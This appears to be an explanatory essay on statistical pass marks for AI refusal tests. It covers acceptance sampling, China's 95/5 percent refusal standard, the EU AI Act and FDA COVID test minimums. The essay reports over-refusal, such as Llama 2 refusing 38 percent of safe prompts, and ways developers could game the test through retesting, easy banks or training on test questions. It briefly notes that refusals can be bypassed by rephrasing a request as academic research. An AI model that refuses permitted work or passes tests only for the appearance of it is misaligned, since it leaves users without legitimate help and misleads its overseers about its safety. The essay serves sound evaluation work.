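# Pass marks for AI refusals: what paired tests of harmful compliance and over-refusal can certify

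## How a pass mark for refusals works

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests. Despite this training, a model may comply with a harmful request, such as explaining how to build a weapon, or refuse a harmless one, such as explaining how to build a weapon in a video game. Anyone deciding whether a model is fit for use, such as a regulator, buyer or developer, needs a limit on how many of these mistakes to accept. Some tests set this limit as a pair of percentages. A Chinese national standard, for instance, requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and at most 5 percent of those in another.

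### Two failure rates

In a paired test, the tester sends a model a set of harmful requests, which it should refuse, and a set of benign requests, which it should answer. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives harmful help. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses. The test sets a limit on each rate.

With only one of the two limits, the test is trivial to pass. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero but is useless, while one that complies with every request gets a perfect score on the safe prompts. The paper's test has 250 safe prompts that are worded like unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts, most of which differ from a safe one by a few words ("kill a person" against "kill a Python process"). The 2023 models it tested included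 near-examples of both extremes. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), refused 38 percent of the safe prompts outright. Mistral's 7B model refused only 0.8 percent outright, and complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

Later models show the same split. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a harmful compliance rate of 0.30 percent and an over-refusal rate of 11.12 percent for Llama-3-8B. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rates are 29.71 percent and 0.26 percent. A buyer who saw only the lower rate for each model would think both were excellent.

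Suppose a model ignores the content of requests, refuses a random share *q* of them and fully helps with the rest. Its over-refusal rate is *q* and its harmful compliance rate is 1 − *q*, so the two add up to 100 percent. If the limits on these rates add up to less than 100 percent, a model that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones cannot meet both, however cautious or permissive its developer makes it.

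One could also combine the two rates into a single score. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports refusal rates on both sets and an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of its refusals that fall on harmful requests. With two sets of equal size, a model that refuses everything gets 100 percent on the first share and 50 percent on the second, for an F1 score of 0.67. That score makes a useless model look mediocre, whereas a separate limit on over-refusal would fail it.

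Both definitions also depend on what counts as a refusal, which varies between studies. Röttger and colleagues label responses by hand and keep a separate category for partial refusals, such as a response that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it. Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6 percent, so its over-refusal rate is either 38 or 59.6 percent, depending on whether partial refusals count. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a program that compares the opening of a response with a list of stock refusals and counts any close match as a refusal, whatever comes afterwards, so many partial refusals are counted as full ones. The harmful compliance rate can be lower than 100 percent minus the refusal rate on the harmful set, because a model can respond to a harmful request with something safe and useful. The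 tester has to settle these definitions before the test, because changing them can alter the result more than most changes to the model would.

### From factory lots to prompts

Testers cannot send a model every harmful request that someone might type. Factories faced the same problem with telephone parts a century ago, and their solution, acceptance sampling, provides most of the theory that a paired test needs.

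The classic account is *A Method of Sampling Inspection* by Dodge and Romig (1929), two engineers of the Bell telephone system. An inspector receives a lot, say 1,000 parts, and examines a random sample. If the number of defective parts in the sample does not exceed a fixed acceptance number, the lot passes. Otherwise the inspector examines the rest. A bad lot will sometimes pass because its sample happens to contain few defects. Dodge and Romig accepted this and proposed to set the chance of it in advance. They defined the consumer's risk as the probability that a lot passes when its defect rate is exactly at the level the consumer will not tolerate. In their worked example, that level is 5 percent and the consumer's risk is 10 percent. For a factory that normally produces 1 percent defective parts, their charts give a sample of 130 parts and an acceptance number of 3.

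Many combinations of sample size and acceptance number give the consumer the same protection but differ widely in the producer's risk, the probability that good product fails. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compare several for lots of 1,000 with an intolerable defect level of 3 percent. An inspector who allows no defects needs to test only 75 parts, but will reject 28.7 percent of the lots from a good factory whose true defect rate is 0.45 percent. Testing 170 parts and allowing two defects reduces that figure to 4.2 percent.

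Dodge and Romig date the idea of consumer's risk to 1924, although *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first use of acceptance sampling to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. The war did spread the method, and according to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, Army tables, Navy tables and research at Columbia University were combined in 1950 into Military Standard 105A. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a later version in 1974 as ISO 2859. The Pentagon has since dropped its own standard in favour of civilian ones, but ISO has kept its standard and published the third edition of *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* in January 2026.

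For a language model, the lot is a population of requests together with the model's responses to them. A defect is either harmful help on the harmful set or a refusal on the benign set. A sampling plan fixes how many prompts the tester uses and how many failures the model may have and still pass.

Copying a plan straight from the military or ISO tables would be a mistake, though. Those tables start from an acceptable quality level, a defect rate at which most lots should pass, and ISO intends them for a continuing series of lots from one production process. Much of the consumer's protection comes from the series, because the inspector switches to a stricter plan when lots start to fail and eventually stops accepting anything. A model that a developer tests once before release is closer to an isolated lot. For isolated lots, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection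 by Attributes* (1989) tells users to start instead from an unacceptable defect rate and a consumer's risk, commonly 10 or 5 percent.

Dodge and Romig's criterion for choosing between sampling plans does not carry over to models either. They minimised the total number of parts inspected, including every part in the lots that failed, but a model that fails has no finite set of remaining requests to check one by one. The pair of risks does carry over.

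### The probability of passing

Let *n* be the number of prompts, *c* the acceptance number and *p* the model's true failure rate. If each prompt is an independent draw, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of passing is

$$P_a = \sum_{d=0}^{c} \frac{n!}{d!\,(n-d)!}\; p^d (1-p)^{n-d}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *d* failures. It is the chance that *d* particular prompts fail and the others do not, multiplied by the number of ways to choose those *d* prompts. The sum includes every number of failures that the pass mark allows.

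The plan's operating characteristic curve plots this probability against *p*. An ideal curve would stay at 100 percent up to the limit and then drop straight to zero, but real curves slope. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that tests 52 items and allows three failures. Product with a true failure rate of 1 percent passes 99.8 percent of the time. At 5 percent it passes 73.9 percent of the time, at 7 percent about half the time, and at 10 percent still 22.3 percent of the time. Applied to models, this plan would pass more than a fifth of those that fail on one request in ten. A pass therefore doesn't establish that a model's true failure rate is at most about 6 percent, even though three failures in 52 is an observed rate of 5.8 percent.

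The consumer's risk is the height of the curve at the unacceptable rate, and the producer's risk is the gap between the curve and 100 percent at a rate that everyone would call good. To design a plan, the tester chooses a point for each risk and searches for the *n* and *c* whose curve passes through or close to both points. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives 1 to 20 percent as the typical range for either risk. It also describes sequential plans, in which the inspector decides after every item whether to stop.

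The simplest plan allows no failures. Suppose a tester wants to show that a model's harmful compliance rate is below 1 percent, with a consumer's risk of 5 percent. A model with a rate of exactly 1 percent has a 0.99 probability of getting through one random prompt without a failure, and a $0.99^n$ probability of getting through *n* of them. The tester needs the smallest *n* that brings this probability to 5 percent or less. The probability is 0.05004 at 298 prompts and 0.0495 at 299, so the tester needs 299 prompts, and the model may not fail on any of them.

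That plan is hard on good models. One that gives harmful help on a single request in a thousand, ten times better than the limit, passes with probability $0.999^{299}$, or 74 percent. The remedy is the one that Dodge and Romig found for telephone parts, a larger sample with some failures allowed. The binomial formula gives these figures for four plans that all hold the consumer's risk at 5 percent for a true rate of 1 percent:

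| Prompts | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 0.1% | Passes if 0.2% | Passes if 0.5% | Passes if 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 46% | 5% |

Even under the largest of these plans, a model whose true error rate is half the limit fails more often than it passes. To pass reliably, a developer needs either a model with an error rate well below the limit or a test with many more prompts.

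### An observed rate and a confidence bound

A tester who already has the result can also work backwards to find which true rates are compatible with it. The answer is an upper confidence bound, a limit computed from the sample that would lie above the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95 percent.

By the rule of three, if none of *n* prompts produces a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which $(1-p)^n$ equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3, because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With no failures, 100 prompts therefore support a claim of "below 3 percent", and 1,000 support "below 0.3 percent". Getting below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

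When there are failures, the tester can use the exact bound that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. In words, it is the true rate at which a result as good as the one observed, or better, would turn up only 5 percent of the time. If *x* is the number of failures, the bound $p_U$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{d=0}^{x} \frac{n!}{d!\,(n-d)!}\; p_U^{\,d} (1-p_U)^{n-d} = 0.05.$$

The left side is the passing probability from before, with the observed count in place of the acceptance number. It falls as the rate rises, so the equation has only one solution, and any higher rate would make a count this low even less likely. With *x* = 0 the formula reduces to $p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is 0.997 percent for 299 prompts. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x) returns the bound for any *x* below *n*. This bound is one-sided. Many statistics programs default to a two-sided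 95 percent interval, which has a higher upper end because it leaves only 2.5 percent above it. With *x* = 0, that upper end is about 3.7/*n*.

GPT-4's result on XSTEST shows how far apart an observed rate and a bound can be. Röttger and colleagues found that it refused all but one of the 200 unsafe prompts. The observed failure rate is 0.5 percent, and the exact upper bound is 2.35 percent. A limit of 1 percent on the observed rate would pass the model. A limit of 1 percent on the bound would fail it, and it would do so without showing that GPT-4 was worse than 1 percent; 200 prompts were too few to show that it was better. (Even the 2.35 percent is generous as a statement about real use, because the researchers wrote the prompts by hand and did not draw them at random from anything. They say themselves that the unsafe prompts are no comprehensive test of safety.)

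A rule that limits the observed failure rate is also a sampling plan, but nobody has worked out its consumer's risk. For example, a rule of "at most 1 percent failures in 300 prompts" allows three failures. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 percent passes about 65 percent of the time, and a model at 2 percent, twice the limit, passes about 15 percent of the time. A rule that requires the upper confidence bound to be below 1 percent allows no failures in 300 prompts, and a model at 2 percent then passes about once in 400 tests. The two rules converge as the sample grows. With 10,000 prompts, the bound stays below 1 percent for up to 83 failures, an observed rate of 0.83 percent. With the few hundred prompts that many tests use, the choice of rule matters more than a modest change in the limit.

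Checking the bound is equivalent to applying a sampling plan with 5 percent consumer's risk at the limit, because the bound lies below the limit exactly when the number of failures is no larger than the plan's acceptance number. The bound also shows how close the result was. The 95 percent describes how often the method works over many tests, not the probability that this particular model is acceptable. That probability also depends on how common bad models are among those submitted for testing, which cannot be learned from the sample. Dodge and Romig chose in 1929 to leave that quantity out of their definition of risk, for much the same reason.

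### Passing both limits

A paired test applies two sampling plans, one to each set, and the model has to pass both. It might seem that two tests at 5 percent risk each let through something like 10 percent of bad models, so that each test ought to be stricter. They do not. Consider a model that is unacceptable on harmful compliance and flawless on benign requests. To pass overall it must at least pass on the harmful set, and the probability of that is at most 5 percent. The benign set can only lower the figure. In symbols,

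$$P(\text{pass both}) \le \min\big(P(\text{pass harmful set}),\; P(\text{pass benign set})\big).$$

The same holds for a model that is unacceptable only on over-refusal. A model at the unacceptable rate on both measures passes 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or once in 400. So each limit can keep its full 5 percent error rate, with no correction for testing two limits.

An unacceptable model is more likely to pass if it has more than one way to do so. If passing either set were enough, a model that was unacceptable on both could pass nearly 10 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²). The same figure applies to a model that is unacceptable on one set if its developer may repeat the whole test once, with fresh prompts, after failing.

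Requiring a model to pass both tests makes a good model more likely to fail by chance. With separate random samples, the probability of passing both is the product of the two passing probabilities. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent on each side, a tenth of each limit, passes one 299-prompt plan 74 percent of the time and two such plans only 55 percent of the time. Using two 628-prompt plans that each allow two failures raises the chance of passing both to about 95 percent, but requires 1,256 prompts instead of 598.

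The limits on harmful compliance and over-refusal need not be equal. Wrongly refusing a recipe does less damage than helping someone build a working explosive, and a tester who tolerates more over-refusal needs fewer prompts to test for it. Showing a rate below 5 percent with no failures allowed takes 59 prompts. But a plan that allows no failures on benign prompts will fail many good models, and a developer whose model keeps failing on over-refusal has a reason to make it more permissive. A tester who wants both limits to be effective should check the producer's risk on each side, and the product of the two passing probabilities, before fixing either sample size.

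### What the mathematics assumes

All these figures rest on four conditions, which factory inspectors could often arrange and which testers of language models often cannot.

- The tester draws the prompts at random from a stated population of requests with known frequencies, the prompt distribution, and the result applies to that population only.
- The outcomes are independent, as in the definition of a random sample by Ben-Haim (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Acceptance Testing*, so twenty rewordings of one request do not count as twenty prompts.
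- The grader, the person or model that labels each response, makes no mistakes, just as Dodge and Romig assumed that inspection never overlooks a defect; where the grader does err, the tester needs its error rates to correct the result.
- The product stays the same, so that users get the very model that the tester examined, with the same system prompt, filters and settings.

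## China's 95 and 5 percent rule

Before offering the Chinese public a chatbot or another generative AI service that could sway public opinion, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The 95 and 5 percent limits come from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that supports these filings. The standard's numbers are simple enough to calculate exactly what a pass shows, and a pass does not show that a service's true error rate is at most 5 percent.

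### A recommended standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, and Tech Jacks Solutions lists it as such, alongside a mandatory standard on labelling AI content. The binding rules are the government's Interim Measures of 2023, which are much vaguer. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on a 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise thought the standard might still become binding in practice, because it specifies the documents developers have to submit when they file.

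The main text sets two requirements for a model's output, both in clause 5.2. At least 90 percent of generated content must be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit "illegal and unhealthy information", and it must answer all others. This second requirement has no percentage, so read literally it allows no mistakes.

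The 95 and 5 percent figures appear only in Appendix B, a collection of reference methods for safety assessments. In the Chinese original, whose official English title is *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the appendix is labeled "informative", meaning not mandatory. So a developer could in principle use another method to show that its model refuses the right questions.

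The two limits were requirements in an earlier technical document but are only suggestions in the national standard, which outranks it. The earlier document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from the committee that later prepared the standard. It has the same two banks of questions and the same limits in its main text, where the refusal rate "shall not be less than 95%". An even earlier draft, translated in 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already included a refusal test.

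### Two banks of questions

The test uses two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions that the model should refuse, and must cover 17 of the 31 risks with at least 20 questions on each. Eight of these risks concern politics and public order, including separatism, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". The other nine are kinds of discrimination. The second bank contains questions that the model should answer, with at least 20 on each of 13 topics, such as China's political system, its history, its "heroic martyrs", gender and health. A tester draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank and checks the responses by hand. The model passes if it refuses at least 95 percent of the first sample and at most 5 percent of the second.

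The first half of the test counts any response other than a refusal as a failure, even a good argument against ethnic hatred, so it doesn't quite measure the rate of harmful compliance. The standard also doesn't define a refusal, so the tester has to decide how to count partial refusals.

The harmful set is also narrower than the list of 31 risks, because the refusal test need not cover disclosing trade secrets or endangering someone's health. The national standard dropped the 2024 document's instruction that developers watch for AI that could write malware or help create biological weapons. According to Bit Wise, political censorship is the main priority throughout the standard.

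Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* explains the 5 percent cap as a measure to stop chatbots from evading all political topics. Most of the 13 topics in the benign set are therefore close to forbidden ones, much as XSTEST's safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. But the cap only requires the model to respond. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, describes a test by the German company Aleph Alpha with 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Repeating doctrine and changing the subject would presumably count as answers under the Chinese rule.

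Testers check the 90 percent requirement for generated content separately, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks. They draw at least 1,000 questions for checking by hand and at least 1,000 for checking by keywords or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). The model must reach 90 percent in both checks. Press reports sometimes conflate this test with the refusal test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, for example, mentions a 2,000-question exam together with the 95 percent refusal rule.

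### What 15 failures in 300 can show

With 300 questions in each half, 5 percent means an acceptance number of 15. The standard doesn't state the risks of this plan, but the chances below follow from the binomial formula. The third column is for a model with the same true failure rate on both halves, and the fourth is for a developer who may draw new questions and try again after a fail.

| True failure rate | Passes one half | Passes both halves | Passes one half within five draws |
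|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98% | 96% | almost always |
| 4% | 85% | 72% | almost always |
| 5% | 57% | 32% | 98% |
| 6% | 28% | 8% | 81% |
| 7% | 10% | 1% | 42% |
| 8% | 3% | 0.1% | 14% |

A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit on both halves of the test is more likely than not to pass either half, because it is expected to fail 15 questions and 15 is still a pass. It passes both halves only about a third of the time. A model that wrongly refuses 6 percent of benign questions, which is over the limit, and makes no mistakes on the harmful set still passes the whole test 28 percent of the time.

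A model that fails exactly 15 of 300 questions has an upper confidence bound of about 7.6 percent on its failure rate. A bare pass therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 7.6 percent, but not that it is below 5 percent.

A tester who wanted to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent could allow only 8 failures in 300. If the true rate were 5 percent, there would be a 3.4 percent chance of 8 or fewer failures and a 6.5 percent chance of 9 or fewer, which is above the 5 percent limit that 95 percent confidence sets. Eight failures in 300 is a rate of 2.7 percent, so the pass mark on the first bank would have to be a refusal rate of 97.3 percent.

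Chinese companies may have reached roughly that mark for other reasons. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply with the standard, recommends demonstrating a refusal rate of at least 97 percent, because provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard requires. With 300 questions, 97 percent allows 9 failures, which lowers the chance of passing for a model that wrongly answers 5 percent of the time from 57 to 6.5 percent. This makes the informal pass mark a far better test of the 5 percent limit than the official one, though nothing suggests that NetEase chose it by calculating a consumer's risk.

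The stricter mark can fail a model that meets the limit. With 8 failures allowed, a model whose true rate is 3 percent, well within the limit, passes one half of the test only 45 percent of the time, and a model at 2 percent still fails about once in seven tests. Using more questions would reduce this problem. With 1,000 questions and 38 failures allowed, a model at 3 percent passes about 94 percent of the time and a model at 5 percent passes about 4 percent of the time. Checking 1,000 questions by hand would not be excessive, since the standard already requires that many in the test of generated content.

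### Trying again

The last column of the table should worry a regulator most. The standard doesn't limit the number of draws or require a developer to report failed ones. A model with a true failure rate of 7 percent has a 10.3 percent chance of passing one half on a single draw. If the developer draws five times without improving the model, the chance that it fails every time is 0.897 to the fifth power, or 58 percent, which leaves a 42 percent chance of at least one pass. At a true failure rate of 6 percent, the chance of at least one pass in five draws is four in five.

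These figures assume new questions for each attempt. If the developer draws every sample from the same bank of 500 questions, of which the model fails 35, a draw of 300 passes only 2.6 percent of the time, and at least one of five draws passes 12 percent of the time. The samples overlap so much that their results vary less by chance. A developer who wants the higher chance of passing has to write new questions between attempts, and the standard encourages frequent updates anyway.

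The words "no fewer than 300" allow a subtler form of retesting. Suppose a model fails on 16 of its first 300 questions, a rate of 5.3 percent. The tester could record a fail or draw another 20 questions. If the model gets all 20 right, it has 16 failures in 320, exactly 5 percent, and passes. A model with a true failure rate of 7 percent has a 23 percent chance of getting 20 questions right in a row. To prevent this, the tester has to fix the sample size in advance.

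Forbidding retests would be harsh, since a good model can fail by bad luck and a developer who has fixed a bad one needs another chance. A regulator could set the number of attempts beforehand and make each one stricter. If 6 failures are allowed in 300, a model with a true failure rate of 5 percent has a 0.7 percent chance of passing a single draw and about a 3 percent chance of passing at least one of five, so the consumer's risk stays below 5 percent across all five attempts. The rule would work only if developers had to disclose every attempt, or if someone else ran the test.

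### What a bank of 500 questions represents

The 300 questions come from a bank of perhaps 500, so the tester has looked at 60 percent of it.

Testing 300 of the bank's 500 questions reveals a great deal about the bank itself. Suppose that the model always reacts to a given question in the same way, and that 15 of the 300 sampled questions fail. If the model failed 34 questions in the full bank, a sample of 300 would include 15 or fewer of them only 3.9 percent of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the model would fail at most 33 of the 500, or 6.6 percent. This limit is tighter than the 7.6 percent for an unlimited population of questions. Asking the remaining 200 questions would give the bank's exact failure rate.

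But the bank's failure rate is useful only if it helps predict failures on the other questions people will type. The random draw doesn't justify that prediction, because someone wrote the 500 questions rather than drawing them at random from what people type. Whether a rate carries over from one set of prompts to another has to be tested and can't be calculated from sampling statistics alone.

The developer usually writes the questions, which gives it more influence over the result than any amount of retesting. A bank of easy questions can satisfy every minimum in the appendix. The requirement covers "obviously extreme" questions, so a developer can fill the first bank with blunt ones that any filter would catch. The benign questions cover 13 topics, including geography, and no model is likely to refuse a question about the length of the Yellow River.

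Training on the test questions is another way to pass. Among its examples of good practice, the standard sensibly suggests that developers build a bank of questions that provoke risky output, use it to improve the model and then retest. But no clause requires the developer to keep those questions separate from the ones in the refusal test. A model trained on all 500 test questions could get a nearly perfect score on them and behave as before on questions it hasn't seen.

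Monthly updating, which the appendix recommends for both refusal banks, partly counters this because the model hasn't trained on the new questions. It also keeps the test current with events and, as Bit Wise points out, with changing censorship directives. But it makes scores from different months harder to compare. If a model fails on 3 percent of the questions in March and 5 percent in June, either the model got worse or the questions got harder, and the two scores alone aren't enough to determine which. A tester could find out by keeping part of the bank fixed and secret from month to month and reporting the results on that part separately.

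### Twenty questions per risk

The minimum of 20 questions for each risk ensures that the bank covers every risk, but 20 questions may be too few to measure reliably how a model handles any one of them.

A draw of 300 from a bank of exactly 500 questions contains, on average, 12 of the 20 questions on a given risk. If the model refuses all 12, the upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that risk is 22 percent. If the tester used all 20 and the model refused every one, the bound would still be 14 percent. A developer who reports "no failures on terrorism" on this basis has shown little more than that the model refuses most such questions.

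Because the limit applies to the overall failure rate, a model can fail completely on one of the 17 risks and still be likely to pass. A model that answers all 20 questions promoting terrorism and refuses the other 480 has a failure rate of 4 percent across the bank. It fails the test only if at least 16 of those 20 questions end up in the sample, so it passes about 95 percent of the time.

Separate limits for each risk would prevent this, but at 59 questions per risk, with no failures allowed, 17 risks would need 1,003 questions. Even a model that fails only one question in a thousand would pass all 17 tests just 37 percent of the time.

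A safeguard that takes less testing would be to keep the overall limit and also cap the failures on any one risk at, say, three. With 12 questions on each risk, a model that fails on half of the terrorism questions would exceed the cap 93 percent of the time. A model that fails 5 percent of the time on every risk would exceed it on at least one risk only about 4 percent of the time. The cap wouldn't certify a low failure rate for any risk, but it would usually catch a model that does very badly on one.

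### Filing in practice

The written test is only part of the process. According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city, a filing goes from the provincial office of the internet regulator to the national one. A service that calls a model someone else has already filed only needs to register. GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025) lists 611 filed services and 306 registered applications as of 1 November 2025, the day the standard took effect. Beijing had 216 filed models by February 2026, and the city government has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

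Developers run the standard's tests themselves. They can hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody did. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal assessments had to sign the report, so they would be answerable for a false one. Developers also submit their question banks, so officials can see whether the questions were easy.

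Officials don't rely on these results alone. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the regulator's staff put their own questions to the models, including ones about President Xi Jinping. Bit Wise therefore describes compliance with the standard as necessary but not sufficient for approval, and expects the official tests to be more rigorous. These tests matter more for a pass mark than any other feature of the system, because developers can't write, train on or redraw questions they have never seen. However, the regulator has not committed to a published sampling plan for this stage, so outsiders can't calculate its risks as they can for the 300 questions.

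Companies also prepare more questions than the appendix requires. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article that puts the requirement at 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline. The low end of the second range is ten times the written minimum. TelecomLive, summarising another *Wall Street Journal* report, describes agencies that coach chatbots for the exam. Coaching could improve a model's behaviour in general or only on the exam, and a developer would have trouble telling which from its own test on familiar kinds of questions.

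Outsiders can check very little of this. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine of those had the result available by launch. The companies may well have tested the others in private, but readers usually can't find out whether a filed model failed on 2 questions or on 15, or on which attempt it passed.

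Under the standard, developers should repeat their own safety assessment after "important" updates. Bit Wise found little guidance in the draft on what counts as important, and the final text is no more specific. CSET, which translated the final standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release new versions.

### Is it a bad rule?

The rule makes more sense as a minimum standard than as a certificate that a model's failure rates are below 5 percent, which is how much of the criticism above treats it. A model with a true failure rate of 10 percent on either bank passes that half about once in 800 tests, so even this loose plan reliably catches models that do badly on their own developer's questions. A company can check 600 responses by hand without a large budget, and scoring them only requires counting failures up to 15. The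 developer also knows the limits in advance and can aim for them, which the companies that helped to draft the standard, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, presumably valued.

The rule also rightly limits both kinds of mistake. A government concerned mainly with forbidden content could easily have limited only failures to refuse. The limit on over-refusal is consistent with Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), which reports that some officials hesitate to regulate too much for fear of holding the country's AI back.

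The defence is weaker on the questions themselves. With an easy question bank, a developer can make the floor as low as it likes, and no acceptance number can fix that. The test also doesn't include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into misbehaving. Bit Wise notes that a model could meet the benchmarks and still answer a question it had refused once a user rephrases it as academic research. The official tests may make up for both weaknesses, but in that case those tests protect the public, and the 95 and 5 percent thresholds mostly screen out applicants who aren't ready for them.

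The obvious improvement would be a common question bank written by someone other than the developer. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have begun to build a state-led safety benchmark, whose targets include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If it also included refusals, different models would face the same questions. Its writers would then have to keep them secret, or developers would train on them.

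### The European approach

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no comparable number. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set in advance and suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't supply the thresholds. For general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", Article 55 requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, or red teaming, which the Chinese refusal test lacks, but it sets no limit on harmful compliance or over-refusal. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards and codes of practice, which could add a percentage without any change to the law.

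A European developer who has to choose a threshold can choose a better or worse sampling plan than 15 failures in 300, so two developers who both report a pass may have met quite different limits.

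## The US minimums for rapid COVID-19 tests

Medical tests can fail in the same two ways as refusals. A rapid COVID-19 test can miss an infection or report one in a healthy person. Its sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. During the pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended a minimum for each. For some uses it also recommended a minimum for the confidence bound, which the Chinese standard lacks. The FDA also had rules about who should be in the study, which probably mattered more than either number.

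### Which minimum applied when

Makers sold the tests under emergency use authorisations, which are temporary permissions. The agency published templates recommending what evidence an application should contain, but a maker could propose other evidence. The first template for antigen tests, which detect proteins of the virus, came out two days after the agency first authorised such a test, as Mezher reported in *FDA authorizes first antigen test for COVID-19, updates EUA templates* (2020). A template for home tests followed on 29 July, according to Citeline's *FDA Boosts Development Of OTC COVID-19 Tests With New Template*.

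By 26 October 2020, the FDA wanted at least 30 positive and 30 negative samples and a sensitivity of at least 80 percent, with no confidence bound. The Government of Canada's *FDA guidance* reproduces that version. The FDA's *Template for Developers of Antigen Tests* still had the same numbers on 6 October 2021.

FDA's *Template for Developers of Molecular and Antigen Diagnostic COVID-19 Tests*, in its home-test version of 9 November 2021, gives two minimums. A kit should agree with a laboratory test on at least 80 percent of the positive samples and at least 98 percent of the negative ones. The template uses the terms positive and negative percent agreement rather than sensitivity and specificity, which is sensible because the laboratory test can also be wrong.

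The confidence bound applied only to repeat testing. FDA's *Supplemental Template for Developers of Molecular and Antigen Diagnostic COVID-19 Tests*, dated 25 October 2021, let makers market a kit to people without symptoms, for use twice over three days, before they had studied it in such people. To qualify, the kit had to detect at least 80 percent of infections in people with symptoms, and the lower end of the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval had to be at least 70 percent. The November template repeats this bound for repeat testing but has none for one-time testing or for specificity.

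### Twenty-four out of thirty

Suppose a maker tests 30 infected people and the kit detects 24. The observed sensitivity is 80 percent, exactly the minimum. But the lower end of the two-sided 95 percent interval is only 61.4 percent by the Clopper-Pearson method, below the required 70 percent, so the kit fails. It would have to detect 27 of the 30 to pass. The templates don't say how to compute the interval, and with the Wilson method, a common approximation, 26 would be enough. A rule with a confidence bound should name the formula so that makers can't choose the more lenient one.

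The binomial formula gives the chance of passing under each rule:

| True sensitivity | Detects at least 24 of 30 | Detects at least 27 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16% | 1% |
| 80% | 61% | 12% |
| 90% | 97% | 65% |
| 95% | almost always | 94% |

A kit that detects only 70 percent of infections passes about one time in six without the bound and almost never with it. But with the bound, a good kit that detects 90 percent fails about a third of the time. Testing more infected people solves this problem. With 90 of them, detecting 80 percent is enough to meet the bound, and in larger studies the point minimum becomes the harder of the two to meet.

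With 30 negative samples, a kit can pass only if it gives no false alarms, because a single one lowers the agreement to 96.7 percent. A kit with a true specificity of only 95 percent would still pass 21 percent of the time. Many studies would have had more negatives, because the agency wanted makers to enrol everyone who came until they had 30 positives and 30 negatives. If one person in ten is infected, 30 positives come with about 270 negatives. A kit with five false alarms then still passes, and the upper bound on its false alarm rate is just under 4 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for a kit with no false alarms in 30 samples. A pass therefore showed more about specificity when the virus was less common during enrolment.

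### Who has to be in the study

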